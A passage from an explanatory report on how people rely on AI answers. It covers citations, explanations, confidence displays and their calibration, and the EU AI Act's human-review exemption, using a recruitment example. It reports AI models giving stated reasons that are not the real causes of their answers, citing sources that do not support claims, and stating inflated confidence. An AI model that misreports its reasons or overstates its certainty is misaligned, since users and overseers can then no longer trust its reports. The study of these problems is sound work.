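People followed the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. The comparisons within each column are more informative. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what an employer would want.

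When Theta was right, though, people did better with both sources and an explanation than with sources alone. At the rates in the table, adding an explanation would lead to more correct answers overall whenever the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would be correct in about 74% of cases with both and 69% with sources alone. But with both, they would also accept more of the AI's mistakes, which could matter more than the average if a single mistake does serious harm.

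Explanations did help people reject wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't added them on purpose, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. Readers may also lose this clue as models learn to write more consistently.

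Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

### When the sources are poor

The links in that experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Outside the laboratory, the cited page often doesn't support the claim, as the broadcasters' tests of AI news answers found. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU before a national referendum. Expert reviewers objected to a source in over a third of the answers that drew on a web search, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. The answers were fluent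 and on topic, so a reader could not have guessed which had poor sources.

Source links can make AI answers more convincing. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier work in which sources seemed to make AI answers more credible and made people more confident in their own answers. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of how people rate AI systems that search the web, users preferred answers with more citations. A company that trains its product to please users therefore has a reason to add links whether or not they support the text.

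Many answers refer to evidence without giving readers any way to find it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. Among replies that contained something checkable and got a response from the user, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% included a written-out web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, but the gap is large. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The records don't show how many users checked the answer elsewhere.

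A link works better when it leads straight to the evidence for one claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window with the steps and results behind a chatbot's statement about some data. People judged correct statements to be more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They judged incorrect statements to be less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with computer code for the same analysis, which most people would have found harder to read.

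### Evidence on the same screen

People check far more often when the evidence is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two short evidence documents without leaving the page; 64% opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

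Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. That gap is much wider than in the experiments with links or disclaimers, but caution was easy in this task because people could reject the verdict by choosing to "do more research", without finding the right answer. Everyone had access to the evidence, so we also can't tell from this study how people would have done without it.

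One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage. The three groups relied on the AI about equally. But 83% of the people who got no explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People seem to have read the explanations instead of some of the evidence, even though the explanations came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

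People who trusted the system more based fewer decisions on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29) and more on the system's explanations (0.26). Both correlations are weak, with trust accounting for 7% to 8% of the differences between people, and they don't show whether trust or the way people made decisions came first. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Others lost trust after finding that a verdict contradicted the evidence. In either case, an employer that tries to make its recruiters trust the software may also be discouraging them from opening CVs.

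In the hiring example, the software could show the relevant line of the CV beside each sentence of its summary instead of only linking to it. The recruiter would see "covered for the warehouse manager for four months" next to "experienced warehouse manager" without having to look for it.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model's explanation of its own answer can be persuasive without describing what produced that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the important causes and how they worked together. By that standard, users shouldn't take a model's stated reasons as a true account. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which leading models could answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, with written reasoning for each. The paper's own method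 found many more cases of unfaithful reasoning. Written reasoning can still influence the answer, however, and according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), it has more influence when the problem is hard and the model has been trained to reason.

Rastogi (2026) ran a test close to the hiring example in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, though the "candidates" were short encyclopedia entries and the models were small. Each model chose one entry and stated what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the rejected entry did contain the fact the model said was missing. For other complaints, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, but not the other two, this changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did.

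If software rejects an applicant with the note "no forklift licence", the recruiter can check the CV for a licence. If she finds one, she has caught a mistake. If she doesn't, the note is accurate, but the software may still have rejected the applicant for some other reason.

### How overreliance and the trust penalty can both be real

People in these experiments followed AI advice too readily, yet in the experiments on the trust penalty, people thought less of others who disclosed using AI. The findings are compatible because the first concerns people's own use of AI and the second concerns how they judge someone else's. Users value the effort AI saves them, but a client may see that saving as laziness. Schilke and Reimann found that frequent AI users penalised others as much as anyone did, so a recruiter might accept the software's list and still think less of a colleague who admits to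 doing the same.

The timing also differs. The user decides whether to rely on the AI while she is working, often before she has formed her own view, whereas the client usually learns about the AI once the work is finished and there is a person to hold responsible for it.

The studies also measured different things. Those on the trust penalty mostly asked people how much they trusted someone, while those on overreliance counted how often people adopted a wrong answer. People can trust an AI less without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that matched each claim in an AI answer to evidence in the source papers and marked claims without support. The researchers trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text significantly more. Checking was tiring and they had little time. Clients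 can behave the same way. The AI labels that Gallegos and colleagues put on political messages had no detectable effect on how persuasive the messages were.

Part of the apparent contradiction may therefore come from comparing one group's attitudes with another group's behaviour. To test this directly, researchers could follow one piece of work from the user to the client and measure both trust and reliance at each stage.

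The client's distrust does not correct the user's overreliance. Suppose a recruiter accepts ten names from the software, and two of them are unsuitable. The hiring manager learns that AI was involved, becomes suspicious and decides to drop two names. Unless she reads the CVs, she can only choose at random, which on average removes 1.6 suitable candidates and 0.4 unsuitable ones, with a 1 in 45 chance of removing exactly the right two.

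## Can displayed uncertainty show people which outputs to trust?

A hiring manager may suspect that two of ten recommended candidates are unsuitable without knowing which two. A confidence figure beside each name could help her decide which to check more closely, but only if the figure is roughly accurate, it differs between good and bad recommendations, and she understands what it refers to. Current systems often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. In the larger recent experiments, displays of uncertainty changed what people believed or checked but did not noticeably improve their decisions.

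### Calibration and two ways to measure it

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are correct. If software marks 100 recommendations "80% confident", about 80 should be right. If only 64 are, the software is overconfident by 16 percentage points.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the recommendations into bins by confidence, such as 70% to 79% and 80% to 89%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share that turned out right, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

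ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here N is the number of recommendations and n_b is the number in bin b. The example has only one bin, so its ECE is |0.64 − 0.80| = 0.16. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

The Brier score looks at each recommendation separately:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula, p_i is the stated probability, and y_i is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each right recommendation in the example adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (64 × 0.04 + 36 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.256. Lower scores are better. Displaying 64% every time would score 0.230. Displaying 50% every time would give the reader no information but would score 0.25, which is slightly better than the score for displaying 80%.

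ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, partly because ECE changes with the choice of bins. The Brier score also rewards honesty, since a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability they really believe. It depends on accuracy as well as calibration, though, so it is only fair to compare systems that answered the same questions.

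In their own test, 15 models answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and stated a probability for every answer. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the 15 models did worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the spread shows that an employer can't assume a recent product has reliable confidence figures.

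### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose two programs each make 200 recommendations and get 160 right. Program A displays 80% confidence on every one. Program B displays 95% on half of them and 65% on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. The recruiter has time to check 100 recommendations against the CVs, and spots every mistake in the ones she checks.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
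| Confidence displayed | 80% on all 200 | 95% on 100, 65% on 100 |
| Recommendations that are right | 160 | 95 + 65 = 160 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| Mistakes found by checking 100 | about 20 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Both programs are perfectly calibrated. With program A, the recruiter has to pick 100 cases at random and finds about half the mistakes. With program B, she checks the cases marked 65% and finds 35 of the 40. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, as program A does.

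Researchers call the missing quality discrimination and usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Program A scores 0.5, the same as chance, and program B scores 0.73.

A calibrated average can also hide differences between groups. Program A might correctly judge 95% of applicants with ordinary careers and 65% of those with unusual ones. Its figure of 80% would still be correct overall, but too low for the first group and too high for the second.

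### Where a confidence figure comes from

One way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to use the probabilities it computes as it writes. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, combined the probabilities of each word's pieces by averaging their logarithms. For a word in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this gives about 0.71, which the screen would show as 29% uncertainty.

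These probabilities are about wording, so a low one may mean only that the model could have used a synonym. The method makes more sense when the whole answer is a single word. Warren and colleagues based the certainty score in their fact-checking experiment on the probabilities the model gave to the verdicts "True" and "False". But companies often don't let customers see token probabilities, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research showing that training models on human feedback distorts these probabilities.

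Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If the software recommends an interview in 16 of 20 runs, it can display 80%. Anyone can do this without access to the model's internals, although it costs 20 times as much as asking once. But a model can make the same mistake every time. Software that always treats a career break as missing experience would reject the same applicant in all 20 runs and display 100%. Disagreement can also be misleading, because answers may vary when two applicants are equally good.

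The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the score is generated text like the rest of the output, and argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often people are right when they express it.

Wang and colleagues found that models' confidence figures bunch together at the high end. They asked three small open models to answer each of a large set of mathematics questions ten times. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high for wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers then trained one of the models with a reward for good calibration. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average (measured by ECE), but did not get better at separating right answers from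 wrong ones (measured by AUROC). The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They explain this by how the training works. The model produces an answer and a confidence figure, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to produce that figure again. If it almost never produces "30%", it has little chance to learn when 30% would be correct. Their remedy is to train the model first on examples that cover the whole range of figures. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target figure for each answer is halfway between the overall success rate and that answer's own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. This improved both calibration and discrimination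 across 16 sets of test questions.

Stated confidence can be useful even without such training. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence values, and its answers were right more often when its stated confidence was higher.

People can also correct a displayed figure without changing the software. If an audit shows that 64% of the recommendations marked 80% were right, the employer can display 64% instead. The figure is then right on average, but all of those recommendations still carry the same number. The audit also requires known right answers, and the correction may not hold for a different kind of job or applicant.

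### When to act on a recommendation

An accurate probability is useful because it can be weighed against what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is right, B the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and C the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. The expected gain from acting is p × B − (1 − p) × C. This is positive when:

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose the recruiter normally phones each recommended applicant before inviting them to a panel interview. Skipping the call saves £20 of her time if the recommendation is right, but wastes £60 of the panel's time if it is wrong. She should therefore skip the call only when the recommendation is more than 75% likely to be right (60 / (60 + 20) = 75%).

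A displayed figure of 80% is above the threshold. If it is accurate, skipping the call saves an average of 0.8 × £20 − 0.2 × £60 = £4 per applicant. But if only 64% of those recommendations are right, she loses an average of £8.80 per applicant. Over 100 applicants, she would expect to save £400 but would lose £880.

The rule can also be used to calculate how much discrimination is worth. With program A, the recruiter would skip all 200 calls and save about £800. With program B, she would skip the calls for the 100 recommendations marked 95%, saving £16 on each, and phone the other 100 applicants as usual. She would save £1,600, twice as much, even though the two programs have the same overall accuracy.

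The confidence level at which a recruiter should act on an AI recommendation varies with the action. Suppose that rejecting an applicant without opening the CV saves £3 of reading time, and that the employer values a missed suitable applicant at £297. The recommendation to reject would then have to be more than 99% likely to be right. Most of the harm from a wrong rejection falls on the applicant, so this threshold will be too low if the employer leaves that harm out of the £297.

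### What people do with a confidence display

The rule assumes that people read a confidence figure as a probability and compare it with a threshold. Experiments suggest that few do.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show uncertainty in more detail. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers written in advance by GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web from the same page. They saw one of four versions:

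- no information about uncertainty
- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- the answer's text with less certain words shaded a darker red

The answers were worded the same way in every version. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people agreed with the AI and how often their final answers were correct.

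| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| For each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed how often people were correct. Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with similar increases for right and wrong answers. In the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, highlighting words had lowered agreement. Shading a few words may have raised it here by making the unshaded ones look as if someone had approved them.

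By contrast, people who saw the diagram of arguments agreed with the AI no more often than those who saw no uncertainty, but they did less checking elsewhere. Their estimated chance of clicking a link fell from 56% to 32%, and their chance of searching the web fell from 34% to 25%. They were also less confident in their final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without leaving the page. Checking less would be reasonable if the scores were good, but they were the model's self-assessments, and participants' accuracy did not improve.

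One point in the diagram's favour is that people who saw it checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so they aimed some of their remaining checks well. The group with no uncertainty display showed no significant difference.

The experiment can't show which level of detail is best, because the displays also differed in other ways. The shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used stated confidence, and the diagram added arguments for and against the answer. The researchers deliberately kept the scores that current methods produce, including overconfident ones, and better scores might have led to better decisions.

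### The many meanings of "85% confident"

*When Should I Trust This?*, a study from October 2026, tested simpler indicators on many more people. Each of its 5,151 American participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The study randomly assigned each participant a right or wrong answer. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one.

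Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a label for high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so the experiment measured how much people followed the indicators, not whether good indicators lead to good judgments.

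The confidence labels had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence ("85%" or "high") at 3.77 and answers marked as low confidence ("30%" or "low") at 3.62, a difference of about 0.15 points. Someone who took the labels literally would have changed their rating by much more.

Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator made no significant difference to their trust in the chatbot. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It also fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, which gives companies some reason to be cautious about the confidence figures they display.

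Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest why the figures had so little influence. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview. A recruiter who thinks "85% confident" means the output has already been checked will open fewer CVs than one who thinks it means the system is wrong about one time in seven.

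An employer could avoid some of this confusion by displaying a track record instead of a confidence level, such as "Of the last 100 summaries with this rating, 64 had no errors." The recruiter could then see that the figure is a count of past summaries and that success means having no errors.

### Confidence in words

Words such as "probably" seem friendlier than percentages, but small changes in phrasing can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

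| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same thing, yet the rates differ by 32 points. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests each is based on about 25 judgments, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a company could considerably raise or lower reliance on its product by rewording the product's expressions of uncertainty, without changing its accuracy.

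Villavicencio and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier one that tested hedges inside full answers. In the earlier experiment, 404 Americans answered eight medical questions in September 2023. Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

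| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |
| AI with "It's unclear, but" | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedge made a significant difference, and it brought people back to roughly the accuracy of those who had no AI at all. (People without AI could still match its answers by chance or through their own research, which is why that group has an agreement rate.)

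The researchers had put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges did not identify the wrong ones. In the group with first-person hedges, people were correct about 76% of the time on hedged answers and 74% on the others. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. This helps when half of the AI's answers are wrong, but it could do harm with a more accurate AI, as could the highlighted words that Bo and colleagues tested.

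### Forecasts, where the outcomes arrive

Confidence figures are easiest to judge in forecasting. On Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems put probabilities on future events, each question eventually has an answer. If an AI system gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by March, then by April anyone can calculate its Brier score for that question, which is 0.09 if the bank cut rates and 0.49 if it didn't. One score is weak evidence, but several hundred forecasts would show whether events the system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

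Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ran a test of this kind on a model's predictions about its own work. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach. It gave each a probability, then tried to settle them all. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. The model solved nine of the other 87.

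| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60% to 69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the success rate was 10.3%. The expected calibration error was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by giving every conjecture a 50% chance, so the figures were useless as probabilities.

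The model's ratings were much better for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, close to program B's. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to pick the highest-rated ones but ignore the percentages themselves. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the solved problems shared a method, so they weren't fully independent.

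An employer's software might be overconfident in the same way without the employer ever discovering it. Khaitan and colleagues could see the overconfidence because every attempt ended in a proof, a counterexample or neither. An employer that interviews only the top 20 of its 200 applicants gets no outcomes for the other 180. It could learn more by also interviewing a few of those 180, chosen at random, and recording its verdicts without showing the interviewers the software's ratings.

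### Recommendations with no right answer

Some recommendations can't be checked later. If software ranks one of two good candidates higher and the employer hires her, nobody will find out how the other would have done in the same job. A confidence of 80% then has no clear meaning, because no one can count how often such rankings are right.

For such cases, Vardi and Sedoc designed tests that repeat, reword, narrow and widen a question. They use four grades, from "no warrant" for a preference that flips when someone repeats or rewords the question to "strong warrant" for one that never flips.

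Suppose software ranks candidate 9 above candidate 10 for a manager's job. The ranking should stay the same if someone reverses the order of the two files or asks which candidate would be worse. If it changes when the job is for a night-shift manager, the recruiter learns which detail of the job to settle before deciding, which she could not have learned from a percentage.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 everyday and professional questions, each with two options and no agreed answer. GPT-5.6 Sol received "no warrant" on 25 of them and "strong warrant" on 36. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, received "no warrant" on 81.

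The grades often did not match the models' stated confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence in their answers on whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue, but both changed their answers when the question was simply repeated. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence in its view on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet that view held up in every test.

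The questions had no right answers to compare against, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that the grades are meaningful. They asked 63 people the same 100 questions. For six of the seven models, people agreed with each other significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation had a higher grade. For five of the seven, the grade and stated confidence together predicted human agreement significantly better than stated confidence alone. In a separate test, experts said in advance which grade each of 40 recommendations should get. Depending on the model, 30% to 60% of the grades matched exactly, compared with 25% expected by chance. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because people can agree on something false.

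Passing the tests also depends partly on luck. In the repetition test, the model answers the original question ten more times. A model that picks the same option 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of picking it ten times in a row, and would then look completely stable.

The full procedure takes about 30 queries for each pair of options. A pool of 200 applicants contains 19,900 pairs, so testing them all would take around 600,000 queries. The employer could test only the near-ties around the cut-off. For 16 applicants, that is 120 pairs and about 3,600 queries, which software can run unattended.

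The recruiter might then see a line such as "Candidate 9 preferred in all repeats and in both orders; preference reverses for night shifts". She can act on that, but she can't put it into the decision rule because a grade isn't a probability. The grade also shares the main weakness of counting repeated answers. Vardi and Sedoc warn that a "stubborn" model could get the highest grade for every recommendation.

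## Does a responsible human reviewer make disclosure unnecessary?

One answer to unreliable AI output is to have a person check it and take responsibility for it. EU law accepts this in place of a label for some published text. This gives readers someone to hold accountable, but reviewers in recent trials often missed AI's mistakes, and how often they did depended heavily on the task.

### What Article 50(4) requires

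Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text, unlike a deepfake, is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

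The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these terms. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Private letters and pages on a company's internal network don't count.

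The Commission reads "public interest" broadly. The term includes politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, along with any economic, financial, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. It covers a lifestyle website's article on how diets affect a disease, but not novels. It covers product descriptions only if they make claims about subjects such as health.

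Review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. A spell-check, a written editorial policy, a check by another AI system or a quick approval isn't enough.

If a publisher uses AI to modify, add to or reformulate a text after the editor has approved it, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated, and any "substantive" AI change ends the exemption. The status of small changes is unclear, since shortening a sentence is a reformulation but may not be substantive. A publisher can avoid the problem by having the editor check the new version.

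Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and a company can hold it. The publisher should make the responsible party's name and contact details easy to find, for example in a website's terms and conditions. Yet the Commission doesn't accept an AI label that appears only in terms of use, because people often don't read them. Readers of a reviewed text may therefore miss the responsible party's details if they appear only there.

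Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organisations, including AI developers, had signed by 31 July, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, lists the code's signs of genuine review: an identifiable person who checked and approved the text, the power to change or reject it, and a record of what that person did. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because the authorities still decide whether a publisher has met the law's requirements.

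### Market commentary and a public body's report

Suppose a bank uses AI to draft a weekly commentary on interest rates and posts it on its website. Article 50(4) very probably applies, because the text deals with a financial development and anyone can read it. The commentary needs no label if an economist checks the figures and the reasoning before publication and the bank takes editorial responsibility, but it does need one if the economist only corrects the grammar. The Commission gives a similar example, in which a listed company can publish an AI-generated sustainability report without a label if qualified staff have reviewed it.

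If the bank sends the same text to one client as private advice, Article 50(4) doesn't apply, whether or not anyone reviewed the text. The client may have more money at stake than a visitor to the website, but this rule doesn't entitle him to a label. Advisers may have other duties, as may lawyers who sign AI-assisted documents. A newsletter that thousands of people can subscribe to probably counts as published.

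Suppose the economist approves the commentary at 8:00, the central bank cuts rates at 8:30, and the AI rewrites the opening paragraph. Her bank must then label the new version or have her review it. If ordinary software had only updated an exchange rate in a table, the exemption should still hold, because AI would not have changed the text.

A health agency's AI-drafted report on hospital waiting times is clearly of public interest, but it needs no label if an official with relevant knowledge has checked its substance and the agency is responsible for it. An official who reads only the summary of a 100-page report would struggle to show that she checked the substance of the rest. If the press office has AI write a shorter version for the website after she signs off, that version needs its own review or a label.

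Article 50(4) covers AI's role in writing a text, not its role in the judgment behind it. If software selects ten hospitals for criticism and an official writes every word about them, the official has no AI-generated text to label. The recruiter's note to the hiring manager falls outside the rule for the same reason, and because it is internal.

### The case for exempting reviewed text

Readers need someone to correct the mistakes they find, and a publisher that could lose money or its reputation has a reason to prevent mistakes. An "AI-generated" label doesn't correct mistakes or create that incentive. Readers already rely on newspapers without knowing who drafted each paragraph, because the newspaper is responsible for all of them.

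Labels also become less informative as AI becomes more common. Suppose AI drafted 90 of a website's 100 articles. An editor properly reviewed 80 of those drafts, and the site published the other ten unchecked. Suppose also that 20% of the unchecked articles contain a serious error, compared with 2% of the rest. If the site labels everything AI drafted, about 4% of labelled articles have a serious error, against 2% of unlabelled ones. If it labels only the ten unchecked articles, the figures are 20% and 2%, so the label becomes a useful warning.

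The exemption also gives publishers a reason to pay for review. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people trusted someone less after an AI disclosure, even one that mentioned that a person had checked the work. If every AI-drafted text needed a label, a careful publisher might lose about as much trust as a careless one.

### The case against the exemption

The same incentive encourages publishers to claim reviews that barely happened. If 40 of the 80 reviews in the example consisted of a glance and a click, those articles would have the error rate of unchecked ones. Then 10% of the unlabelled articles would contain a serious error instead of 2%, and readers couldn't tell which ones to doubt. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authorities, but a reader who doesn't know that AI wrote a text has little reason to suspect one.

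Trusting News found that most readers also want to know about AI use. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* quotes a statement about the code that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they read. Article 50(4) gives them a narrower right. The Commission hopes disclosure will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI", according to its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Readers of a reviewed text can't do this if they don't know AI was involved. For example, someone who knows that AI sometimes rewrites quotations might check one before repeating it.

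Wanting to know about AI involvement doesn't prove that a label would improve anyone's judgment, and the accountability argument holds if reviews are real. But reviews can be nominal even when everyone involved is sincere. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in recruitment. Most felt they made the decisions themselves. Yet one said she could "almost blindly" send candidates to interview once her AI agent had approved them, and that she still felt in control because the agent did what she told it. Another didn't think she had to double-check the candidates her software filtered out. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

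AI had also written many of the job requirements, interview questions and scoring guides that these recruiters used. A recruiter who carefully compares a candidate with such a guide is still applying standards that AI helped to set. Surati and colleagues found most of their participants by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn, so the interviews show how nominal review can happen but not how common it is.

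### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The closest test of editorial review is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

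*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilot projects, nearly all AI-drafted messages needed editing before doctors could send them. Doctors may still have missed errors, because the drafts tended to be long and a doctor can shorten one without noticing a wrong dose. Counting edits therefore doesn't show how many mistakes a reviewer caught.

#### Doctors with AI training

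*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors.

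About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

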